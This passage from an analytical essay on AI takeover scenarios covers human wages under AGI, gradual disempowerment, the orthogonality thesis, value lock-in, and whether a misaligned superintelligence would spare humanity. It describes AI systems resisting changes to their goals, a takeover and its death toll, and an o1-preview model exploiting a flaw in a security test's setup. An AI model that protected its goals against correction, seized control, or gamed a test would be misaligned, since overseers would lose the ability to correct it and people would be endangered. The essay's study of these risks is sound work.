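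The same limit would apply to people. Suppose that someone can translate four pages or answer ten emails in an hour, and that an AI could do the same translation for ten cents' worth of compute and the same emails for two cents' worth. The person has a comparative advantage in translation. If the person translates, the employer can spend the ten cents saved on having the AI answer fifty emails, five times as many as the person would have answered in the hour. Hiring the person therefore brings a gain, but the gain is worth only ten cents. No employer would pay more than that for the hour, so the person would earn at most 80 cents in an eight-hour day.

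In practice the person might earn nothing, because hiring people takes effort and people make mistakes. Duvenaud points out that firms don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour (which would also be illegal). Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that an AGI would find it useful to trade with people even if they were like ants to it, because its own time would have other uses. On that reading, the model supports the argument but shows how little people might get from the trade.

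Whether anyone could live on ten cents an hour depends on what ten cents would buy. AI would make many goods cheaper, and Restrepo shows that if labour and compute are the only scarce resources, total wages can't buy less than they did before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce things for one another as they used to, so the wider economy has to offer them at least as much. This applies to workers as a group, so a translator's real wage could still fall while a plumber's rose.

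The guarantee also fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land. Farmers in the zone without AI would need fields, and a data-centre company might outbid them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, but that would be much better for landowners than for tenants.

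Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, which seemed to support it, but has mostly stayed far below that since, and median real wages have not fallen. This is some evidence that the machines of the past half-century were more like railways, which created work for horses, than tractors, which replaced them. We can infer little from it about a machine that could do all human work, which is what Restrepo assumes.

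### Owning the machines, taxing them or preferring people

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that might replace them and vote to tax them. Wiblin put to Duvenaud the objection that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English landowners had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but somehow missed out on most of the new wealth. He also mentioned kings, who once had absolute power and are now figureheads.

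Neither example fits very well. Some landowners made fortunes from the coal under their estates and the towns built on their fields. English kings lost much of their power through violence or the threat of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. But kings do illustrate that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone, a possibility Sienicki and Sienicki also describe.

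Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" about why people couldn't collect a small rent forever. He worries that they would own an economy they neither ran nor understood, and would depend on others to respect their property rights. Today someone who loses their savings can go back to work, but that would help little in an economy that hardly paid for human work. He thinks people might live comfortably for a long time before this became a problem. The danger would come when the machine economy had grown so much that land or power became scarce again, and a family's acre could support millions of digital minds instead.

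Ownership also protects only the people who own something. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to think all humans would lose power if AI were aligned. Once citizens' labour had lost its value, power might pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. This seems right, and it means some human preferences could still matter a great deal. Everyone else would depend on these few people caring about them, which is closer to the gerbil's position than to a voter's.

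Voters could try to prevent this by redistributing the income. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes A-corps, human-owned companies run by AI, and makes a similar case against the charge that they would speed up disempowerment. It argues that humans could still vote and regulate AI, and could use the gains from automation to fund tax credits or a basic income.

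Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state, so people would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them. Duvenaud adds that under a fixed budget for a basic income, one group could get more only if another got less, so people would have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserved less support. He concedes that they might also campaign together for a larger budget.

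Countries that live on oil revenue offer some evidence on this. Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway pays its oil revenue into a public fund under democratic control. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that setting up good institutions in advance can help a great deal. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so their government still needs them.

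Some buyers might also insist on a human. Restrepo doubts it, asking whether anyone would choose a human therapist over a tireless AI system as good as a team of the world's best therapists. But people still watch human chess players, although a phone can beat them all. If a customer will accept only a human, no amount of compute can replace the worker, so Restrepo's first assumption fails for that job and the ten-cent ceiling does not apply. Horses kept a few jobs of this kind, such as racing and pony rides. Customers would still need money to pay these workers, though, and if wages elsewhere had collapsed, most of that money would have to come from capital or the state.

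### Whether people would resist

Scenarios of gradual displacement tend to leave out people fighting back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. In both accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although past technologies have provoked movements and counter-movements. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval before AI is capable enough to justify the fear. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

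This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment will happen if current trends continue, because people may not let them continue, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that no AI will take anyone's job, then find that competition leaves them no workable way to keep the promise. Past resistance also worked partly because employers and governments needed the people resisting. A general strike can halt a country only if the country depends on its people's work. If so, resistance would be easiest early on, when people had lost little and had the least reason to resist.

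## The view that human values could live on in the AI's own goals

While people are still building AI systems, they can try to shape those systems' goals, and this influence might last after strikes, votes and off switches have stopped working. Gerbils never had a similar influence on human goals because they did not build humans. This difference is probably the best reason to reject the gerbil analogy, because it would hold even if superintelligence were as far ahead of people as people are of gerbils.

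Dog breeding is a closer comparison in this respect. Over many generations, people bred dogs that enjoy human company. If a Labrador became more intelligent than its owner, it might still enjoy her company. But breeders don't get exactly what they want. People bred border collies to herd sheep, and some of them also try to herd children and bicycles. AI developers could get similar surprises from a much more powerful system.

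### The orthogonality thesis cuts both ways

Human goals could survive in a superintelligence only if becoming superintelligent didn't destroy them. The usual reason for thinking it wouldn't is the orthogonality thesis, which pessimists also rely on. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

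Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well to satisfy it. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could plan extremely well without fully understanding them.

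A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily conclude that it should treat people well, or that human concerns were beneath it. If it could devote itself to counting sand, it could devote itself to human health, friendship or gardening, and its greater intelligence wouldn't give it a reason to stop. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, and that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals.

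Bostrom notes in a footnote that a goal can be possible without being easy to instil, and he thought it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of calculating the digits of pi than one with human values. He wrote this in 2012, before developers trained large systems on huge amounts of human writing. Those systems learn a great deal about what people value, which may make human values easier to instil than they seemed then. But learning what people value is different from having those values, just as con artists are often very good at working out what people care about without caring about it themselves.

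### Why a system might protect its goals

Suppose people did build a system whose goal was to prevent malaria, and somebody offered to change it so that its goal was to grow tulips instead. The system would predict that more people would get malaria after the change, and it would refuse because it would judge that outcome by its current goal. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. He thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself needn't preserve any particular copy as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. The argument applies only to final goals, so the system would still switch from mosquito nets to vaccines if vaccines worked better.

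Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of its goals to save storage, if that part was very unlikely to affect a decision.

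The same reasoning applies to bad goals. A system whose goal was to grow tulips would resist anyone who tried to make it care about malaria, so developers might not get a second chance to set its goals. But having a reason to keep a goal doesn't guarantee that a system will keep it. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. If training gave an AI system similarly unclear goals, it might not resist much when they changed.

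### Values that last a million years

Lock-in occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that human-level AI would be enough. They mostly leave open how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

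An institution that wanted to preserve its values would first have to store them in a form that could deal with new situations. People who read the Bible today can't ask its writers what they think about genetic engineering. An AI mind, or a digital copy of a human brain, could hold both the values and the ability to apply them, and the institution could restart it whenever a hard case came up. The institution would then need to staff itself with AI systems that shared those values. It would also need enough military and economic power to prevent others from overthrowing it.

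Most causes of past governments' collapse might no longer apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. AI soldiers that shared the government's goals would not stand aside during a coup, as human soldiers have. Software also doesn't have to age and die as human leaders do, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing.

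As an extreme case, they imagine the institution assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion a year, which a world government could afford. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

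Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about the stability of a civilisation that stayed on Earth for millions of years and stopped developing. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals while continuing to learn, although they know of no credible argument that total stability is impossible. Barring alien interference, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years. Holden Karnofsky made a similar claim in a series of essays but was less comfortable with it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

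The argument also assumes that somebody has solved a fairly simple version of the alignment problem. The developers would not need to align anything much cleverer than a human, and they could use slow, expensive methods if the institution was powerful enough to ban its competitors. If they failed, AI systems with other goals would probably rule instead.

### Whose values would survive

One person's values could live on in AI systems while most people's values counted for nothing. Forethought lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by AI. Suppose a general used obedient AI systems to seize power and told them to make everyone worship as he did forever. The systems would have fully inherited their goals from a human, but those goals would reflect only the general's values.

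Taking the goals from everyone alive would be fairer, but it would leave out people who are not yet born. If AI systems had adopted the majority views of Europeans in 1700, they might now be defending the slave trade. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later generations would then have some influence, because the systems would aim to follow their votes even if voters couldn't force them to. The equivalent for gerbils would be a household that wanted above all to do whatever the gerbils voted for. Voting would not help much if people couldn't understand what they were voting on, and they might not have clear preferences about such a world at all.

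### Whether greater intelligence would change the goals

The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend in a weak form than in a strong one. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defines the weak form as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that combining high intelligence with a particular goal involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. He gives the example of an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either.

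Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false and has some doubts about the weak form. In her view, an agent's goals depend partly on its intelligence. As agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change, though not all in the same direction.

One of her arguments is about consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay 10p each time to swap a drink for one they like better. After three swaps they would have the drink they started with and be 30p poorer. Clever agents would notice this and tend to revise their preferences until nobody could exploit them this way. So it would be awkward to combine very high intelligence with badly inconsistent values, and humans probably have plenty of those.

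A related argument is that agents define their goals using the concepts with which they describe the world (their ontology), and they replace those concepts as they learn. People, for example, evolved desires for things such as food and social acceptance long before anyone knew any physics. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory way to translate old goals into a much more accurate picture of the world. A paperclip may be a natural thing to want at about the human level of intelligence but a rather arbitrary one far above it.

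She also questions whether minds have separate compartments for beliefs and values. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain. Having an umbrella would be worth £10 to her in the rain, and carrying it on a dry day would cost her £1 in inconvenience. Ben thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and his figures are £4 and £1.60. The expected benefits of taking an umbrella are

Ann: 0.2 × £10 − 0.8 × £1 = £1.20
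Ben: 0.5 × £4 − 0.5 × £1.60 = £1.20.

Two people can make the same choice because one thinks rain is more likely and the other minds getting wet more, and nobody could tell from the choice which is which. Taylor shows more generally that one can always adjust an agent's probabilities and keep its choices the same by adjusting its values. Learning changes beliefs, so if there is no clear line between beliefs and values, learning might change values too. She considers this argument weaker than her argument about consistency. It also concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and developers might be able to look inside the system.

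If Taylor is right, people can't simply write down their values and expect a superintelligence to keep them unchanged. But the AI researcher Wei Dai replied that alignment would matter as much as ever as long as mature superintelligences could end up with different values, only some of which people held or ought to hold. He added that Yudkowsky and others had recognised similar complications early on, which is why they proposed aiming for extrapolated preferences, or what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

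This seems a good reply to the claim that goals change, since people often welcome such changes. Someone who stops paying for pointless swaps of drinks hasn't lost anything they cared about. The reply is weaker if intelligence determines nearly everything. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about "3 degrees off", or nearly parallel, though she admits it's unclear what question this answers. If the guess is even roughly right, the goals people gave a superintelligence would make little difference in the end.

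The philosopher Nick Land goes further and rejects the orthogonality thesis. He starts from the motives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro identified, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Land thinks these are the only real purposes, and Pollack (2017) quotes him in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Parental love, for example, helped genes to spread, and only later did parents come to value it for itself. On Land's view, a superintelligence would discard such leftovers and pursue its own improvement.

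Land may be right about where human values came from, but this doesn't show that anyone must abandon them. People who understand evolution still adopt children and use contraception. If evolution could turn a means of reproduction into something people value even when it doesn't help them reproduce, training might also lead an AI system to value for its own sake something that began as a means. Pollack accepts that Land's account of nature may be true, but argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, then improving intelligence isn't one either, and he is free to choose the happiness of human societies instead.

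### Competition between AI systems

Human values might also disappear because the AI systems that hold them lose out to others. Suppose some systems spend part of their resources on people, while others spend everything on growth. The second group will grow faster and eventually own almost everything, even if no system's values ever change.

The speed of this process depends on how much it costs to care about people. If systems that reinvest everything grow by 20 per cent a year, systems that give people 1 per cent of their income and reinvest the rest grow by 19.8 per cent. If the two groups start out equal, the generous group will still be about 85 per cent as large as the other after a century, but only about 19 per cent as large after a thousand years. The generous group could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything now and helping people later, but this would not help people who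 needed food in the meantime.

Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons why competition might not determine which goals prevail. If systems could gather resources equally well whatever their final goals, no set of goals would have much of an advantage. And an institution that already dominated the world could stop rivals from getting started.

An essay in Palladium argues that no such institution could hold together. Any system large enough to run the world would need specialised parts, such as armies, industries and cities, whose interests would conflict even if they agreed about ultimate values. With no outside enemy to unite them, they would compete for power and occasionally fight, and war would destroy any values that didn't help to win it. The essay also argues that success undermines values. Its example is liberty, which Americans had a fairly clear idea of in the 18th century but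 which has become ambiguous in the society it helped to create.

This is a reasonable description of human empires, whose generals and governors wanted power for themselves. It's less clear that it applies to copies of one AI system that all want the same thing and can inspect one another. Palladium doubts the copies could ever be sure of one another, citing results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. But those limits don't prevent useful checks in particular cases. No general method can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can prove that many individual programs do. The copies could cooperate on good evidence, without proof, as people do.

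The essay's argument is stronger if no single company or country dominates. If several keep competing to build AI systems, none can forbid the others to build systems that care less about people. Human values would then be safest if keeping them put a system at very little disadvantage.

### How much would remain after a hundred generations

AI systems may design their own successors, and each could make small mistakes when passing on its goals. If every generation keeps a fraction r of what mattered in the previous one, the fraction left after n generations is

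R = rⁿ.

| Kept by each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each generation of an AI system passed on 99 per cent of its values to the next, and a generation lasted only a month, almost two-thirds of what people had originally cared about would be gone in just over eight years. The system would still seem very reliable to anyone who checked it once. The loss might be even worse, because values may not work when some of them are missing, just as a telephone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person.

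Error correction could break this model, which assumes that each generation copies only from the one before and that nobody repairs the losses. Computers already copy files over and over without gradual decay, because they can detect and correct errors. To apply the idea to goals, suppose that each separate value has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost at each handover. If three systems interpret the values independently and the institution accepts the majority view, it loses a value only when at least two of them make the same mistake. The chance of that is

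3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent, and about 97 per cent of the values would remain after 100 generations. With five systems the figure would be about 99.9 per cent. An institution could also keep an untouched copy of the first system and ask it to check each new generation, so that errors would not build up from one generation to the next.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend both methods, along with regularly resetting systems to an earlier state. But majority voting works only if the systems make different mistakes. A fact or persuasive argument that reached all of them might change them all in the same way, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The untouched copy would not have this problem until somebody explained the new situation to it, which might mean telling it the same fact or argument.

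It might also be hard to say whether such a change was a mistake. A system that gave up a cruel rule after hearing a good argument would have drifted by this measure, but many of the people who wrote the rule might have given it up too if they had heard the argument. An institution that feared drift more than error could keep its original values almost perfectly, including those its founders would have come to regret, by stopping its systems from considering such arguments or by halting philosophical and technological progress altogether.

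## The view that humans would keep a small share

An AI system could take nearly everything and still leave people enough to live well. People who expect this can accept that humans would lose their leverage and that developers would fail to give the system human goals. They argue that sparing humanity would take so few of the system's resources that even a faint reason to do it would probably be enough. Humans would then be like a gerbil whose owner rarely thinks about it but keeps filling the food bowl.

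Much of the debate took place in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post in which Soares restated the case that a completely indifferent system would kill people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the important question was whether the system would care about people even a tiny amount. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50, not 99, per cent.

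### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Suppose a system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth has a radius R of about 6,371 km and orbits at a distance d of about 149.6 million km. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so the share that reaches the Earth is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

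or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky used this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared it to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

The gap might have to be larger because the Earth moves, and a collector that is out of the way in March could block the light in June. If the collectors couldn't be moved, the system would have to leave a gap all the way around the Earth's orbit. It would then give up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. But a system that could enclose the Sun could presumably also steer its collectors.

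People could also survive on much less light than the Earth now gets. MIRI points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. That counts only the energy in their food. Crops that turned 1 per cent of light into food would need a hundred times as much power in light, still less than a thousandth of what falls on the Earth.

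Christiano thinks the system's main loss would come from delay. Very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate, and he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow a system down by about a month. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. This is within Christiano's range for the total loss, between a billionth and a trillionth of the system's resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also puts the loss from preserving the Earth below a billionth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive only as digital copies might use about a trillionth.

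A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano says most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. He concludes that when something costs so little, even a very weak preference will determine whether it happens.

Yudkowsky argues instead that the small size of the share is no reason to expect humans to get it. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he has $170 billion, since he can always spend the $77 on something he does want. If he tried to fund every $77 project, he would run out of money after about two billion of them. Offering him a biscuit in return wouldn't help if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

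Both arguments are consistent with a simple rule. If w is the value the system places on sparing people, as a share of the value of everything it could obtain, and c is the share of its resources that sparing them costs, it will spare them when

w > c.

If c is a billionth, a system with a w of one millionth will easily spare people, but one with a w of zero won't, however small c becomes. MIRI and Christiano disagree about how likely a system is to want to keep people alive. MIRI accepts that 800 gigawatts would be enough if a system wanted to, and Christiano doesn't claim that a system with no such motive would spare them.

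### Whether a system would care a little

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed so far, and Christiano thinks they devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He finds it odd to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. He also expects minds to have many separate preferences, which gives concern for others many chances to appear. If a mind has n independent preferences, and each has a probability q of including some concern for people, the chance that at least one does is

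1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a thousand preferences and a probability of one in a thousand for each, this comes to about 63 per cent. The preferences may not be independent, though, since they would all come from the same training. The formula applies equally to unwelcome preferences, such as a wish to remodel people or turn the Earth into a data centre.

Soares thinks that making a system care a tiny bit about people, in a way that survived as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. One reason is that many preferences resemble concern for people but wouldn't protect anyone. A system that enjoyed human conversation might get more of it per watt from simulated people, just as someone who likes birdsong might buy a recording instead of feeding blackbirds. Such a system might devote no resources to living people, because it could always use those resources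 slightly better elsewhere. Soares says he would not count a future full of optimised imitations as one in which the AI spared humanity.

In a related exchange, Christiano replied that people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask what it wanted, and would stop if it hated what they came up with. He said they wouldn't need an exact theory of what was good for it to avoid murdering it. Soares worried that granting people's wishes could ruin them even if they agreed to every step. For example, teenagers with dreadful philosophies might commit to them permanently. But he partly came round to Christiano's view, accepting that a system with foreign goals might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

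Christiano is right that respecting an objection is simpler than working out someone's ideal future. Training may also push AI systems toward respecting objections, because seeming kind earns them approval, although a system could learn to seem kind only for the approval.

A reader's reply to Redwood Research argues that a takeover would itself be evidence that developers had failed to make the system care about people for their own sake, because a system that did care probably wouldn't have taken over. The reader gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the system would care even a little. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but developers could also succeed partly. The system might then take over but still care enough to spare people, just as those who seize control of a company rarely kill its staff.

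The system might also spare people because it expects a reward from someone else, such as aliens it might meet later. Christiano also suggests that humans could create simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward it there for treating people kindly. An AI that had really won but couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare people. Greenblatt takes these ideas seriously but wrote under Soares's post that depending on them seems "totally insane". Soares accepts that a system might sell stored human minds to aliens, but few people who hope to survive have that outcome in mind.

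Sparing people could set back one AI system much more than it would set back AI systems as a whole. If several systems were fighting, a delay of a few days might decide which one won. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A weaker system might also kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of defeating them.

Redwood Research puts rough numbers on these possibilities, all on the assumption that misaligned AI systems have taken over.

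| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if growth has not already killed everyone |

Greenblatt rounds the total chance of extinction to 25 per cent and estimates that about 35 per cent of people would die in the remaining cases. On average, then, about half of all people would die:

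0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

These figures depend heavily on a guess about how likely the system is to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts that chance at 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive is enough at 80 per cent, which makes 68 per cent for both. If the first number were 10 to 15 per cent, as the reader thinks, the combined chance would be only 8 to 12 per cent. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and he has revised his own estimates. In 2023 he first put the chance that the AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and later at about 20 per cent.

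People might also survive without living well. A system with a very weak motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Soares is more concerned about losing the rest of the universe, which he thinks humanity could use to make something wonderful. Another commenter on his post replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

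### What people do for weaker animals

People's treatment of animals is evidence about whether a powerful group that cares a little about a weaker one will leave it a small share. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, people about 390 million and wild marine mammals about 40 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, roughly the same as domestic dogs and less than 2 per cent of the weight of all mammals. The same group later estimated that in 1850 wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, as much as people and their domestic mammals did then.

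The mammals that people eat, milk or love have done best by total weight, but that is a poor measure of whether an animal gets what it wants. Dairy farmers commonly take a calf from its mother within a day or two of birth, and both may call for each other afterwards. The cow has food and shelter because she produces milk. Soares expects cattle numbers to collapse if lab-grown meat becomes cheap, as horse numbers did after the car arrived. He adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

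Pets are better evidence of concern, but owners neuter cats without knowing whether the cats would agree. Many people love pugs for their flat faces, which can make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Soares worries that humans would be replaced with something more appealing, much as people bred the descendants of wolves into pugs.

Even a careful owner can misread what a gerbil wants. Caged gerbils often dig in a corner for long periods, so an owner might think they want more sand. In experiments in the 1990s, Christoph Wiedenmayer found that young gerbils with sand still developed this habit, while those with a suitable artificial burrow did not. The gerbils seem to have wanted somewhere to retreat to more than something to dig. Unlike gerbils, people could tell an AI system that it had misjudged what they wanted, but this would help only if the system took what they said into account.

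The decline of wild animals doesn't tell us much about a superintelligence that could spare humanity with a billionth of its resources, because protecting wild animals takes much more. They need land that people want for farms, roads and houses. They have declined even though the world spent more than $120 billion on protecting nature in 2019, over a billion times the $100 a year in Christiano's comparison. Some of this spending was for people's own benefit, such as protecting fisheries and water supplies.

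Eggs are an example where sparing animals would cost people less. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks every year because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can identify males before they hatch, so hatcheries can discard the eggs instead. This adds about a cent or two to the cost of each egg sold, or $2 to $4 a year for someone who eats 200 eggs. Germany and France have banned most chick culling, but hatcheries in most other countries still do it. So people do fail to pay small costs, but some pay them once enough voters care. Even $3 is a ten-thousandth of a $30,000 income, which is 100,000 times the billionth in dispute.

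The animal evidence supports Christiano's claim that an intelligent species can care about weaker creatures and make some sacrifice for them. It gives less support to the hope that those creatures will get what they would choose.

### Coexistence without concern

Humans might also survive because fighting them would not be worth the trouble. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. For example, gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves appear to leave the young alone because they catch more rodents near the monkeys, and they may keep other predators away. Divers and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore most plankton.

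Brennan-Marquez accepts that a misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe, but he doubts that greater ability makes that more likely. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. A device that could wipe out all jellyfish, for example, might also let a diver deal with just the one in the way.

However, the resources needed to destroy a rival and to avoid it need not fall by the same amount. If destroying a rival used to take 100 units of resources and avoiding it took 50, avoidance was the better choice. If improved technology cuts these amounts to 1 and 2, destruction becomes the better choice. We can't tell in advance from greater ability alone which amount will fall more, but that is no reason to think avoidance will remain the better choice.

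The evidence also has a selection effect, because a count of the species that now live alongside people leaves out the ones that people wiped out, such as the dodo and Steller's sea cow. Early humans probably helped wipe out many large mammals too, including giant ground sloths.

Each arrangement becomes less secure as the gap in intelligence grows. Bees benefit from pollinating crops because people have no cheap substitute for them, but a superintelligence might build a substitute for anything humans do. Avoidance works when a fight would hurt the stronger side, and humans might not be able to hurt a superintelligence. Indifference can keep the weaker side safe across any gap, but only if the stronger side wants nothing the weaker side needs. Plankton do badly when people change the temperature and chemistry of the sea, even though nobody is thinking about plankton.

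So indifference would protect humans only if AI systems had modest wants. MIRI doubts that they would, because a company whose system retired to the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another. Yudkowsky also points to a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, restarted the program and made it print the answer. But a system could persist at a set task without wanting unlimited energy. It could work hard on a cure for cancer, for example, and then stop. However, Redwood Research notes that if there were many systems, rapid expansion would require only some of them to want it, unless the others stopped them.

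### Bargains that a court would enforce

People might do better if they could make binding agreements with AI systems before the gap between them became very large. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their aims can conflict with the public's.

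They start from current law, under which a developer can switch off or retrain an AI system it owns, so each side may want to strike first. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets one point more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each from peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

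Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off also has problems, because the AI couldn't be sure that people would keep the promise as it became more capable, and people would lose roughly what the AI gained from it. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares such a promise to the protection from needless harm that people give some animals, and predicts that it would have little effect on the conflict.

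Salib and Goldstein propose many small deals between people and AI systems. For example, people might give a system some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer drug. A single contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. If future trade were worth 5 points to each side, peace would give each side 8 points in the table above, while a surprise attack would still give the attacker only 4, so neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1 point rather than 0. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

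This protection weakens as the gap grows. An AI system does better by keeping the peace as long as

T > S − L,

where T is what it expects to gain from future trade, S is what it could gain by seizing people's property, and L is what the fight would cost it. As the system moves further ahead, people have less to sell it and less ability to hurt it, so T and L both fall. S need not fall, because people would still be sitting on land and sunlight.

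Salib and Goldstein limit their case to moderately powerful systems, roughly at the human level. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also think some superintelligent systems might stay out of that category for a long time, because humans could keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work. The examples of the grain field and the ten-cent wage give reason to doubt that this advantage would be enough.

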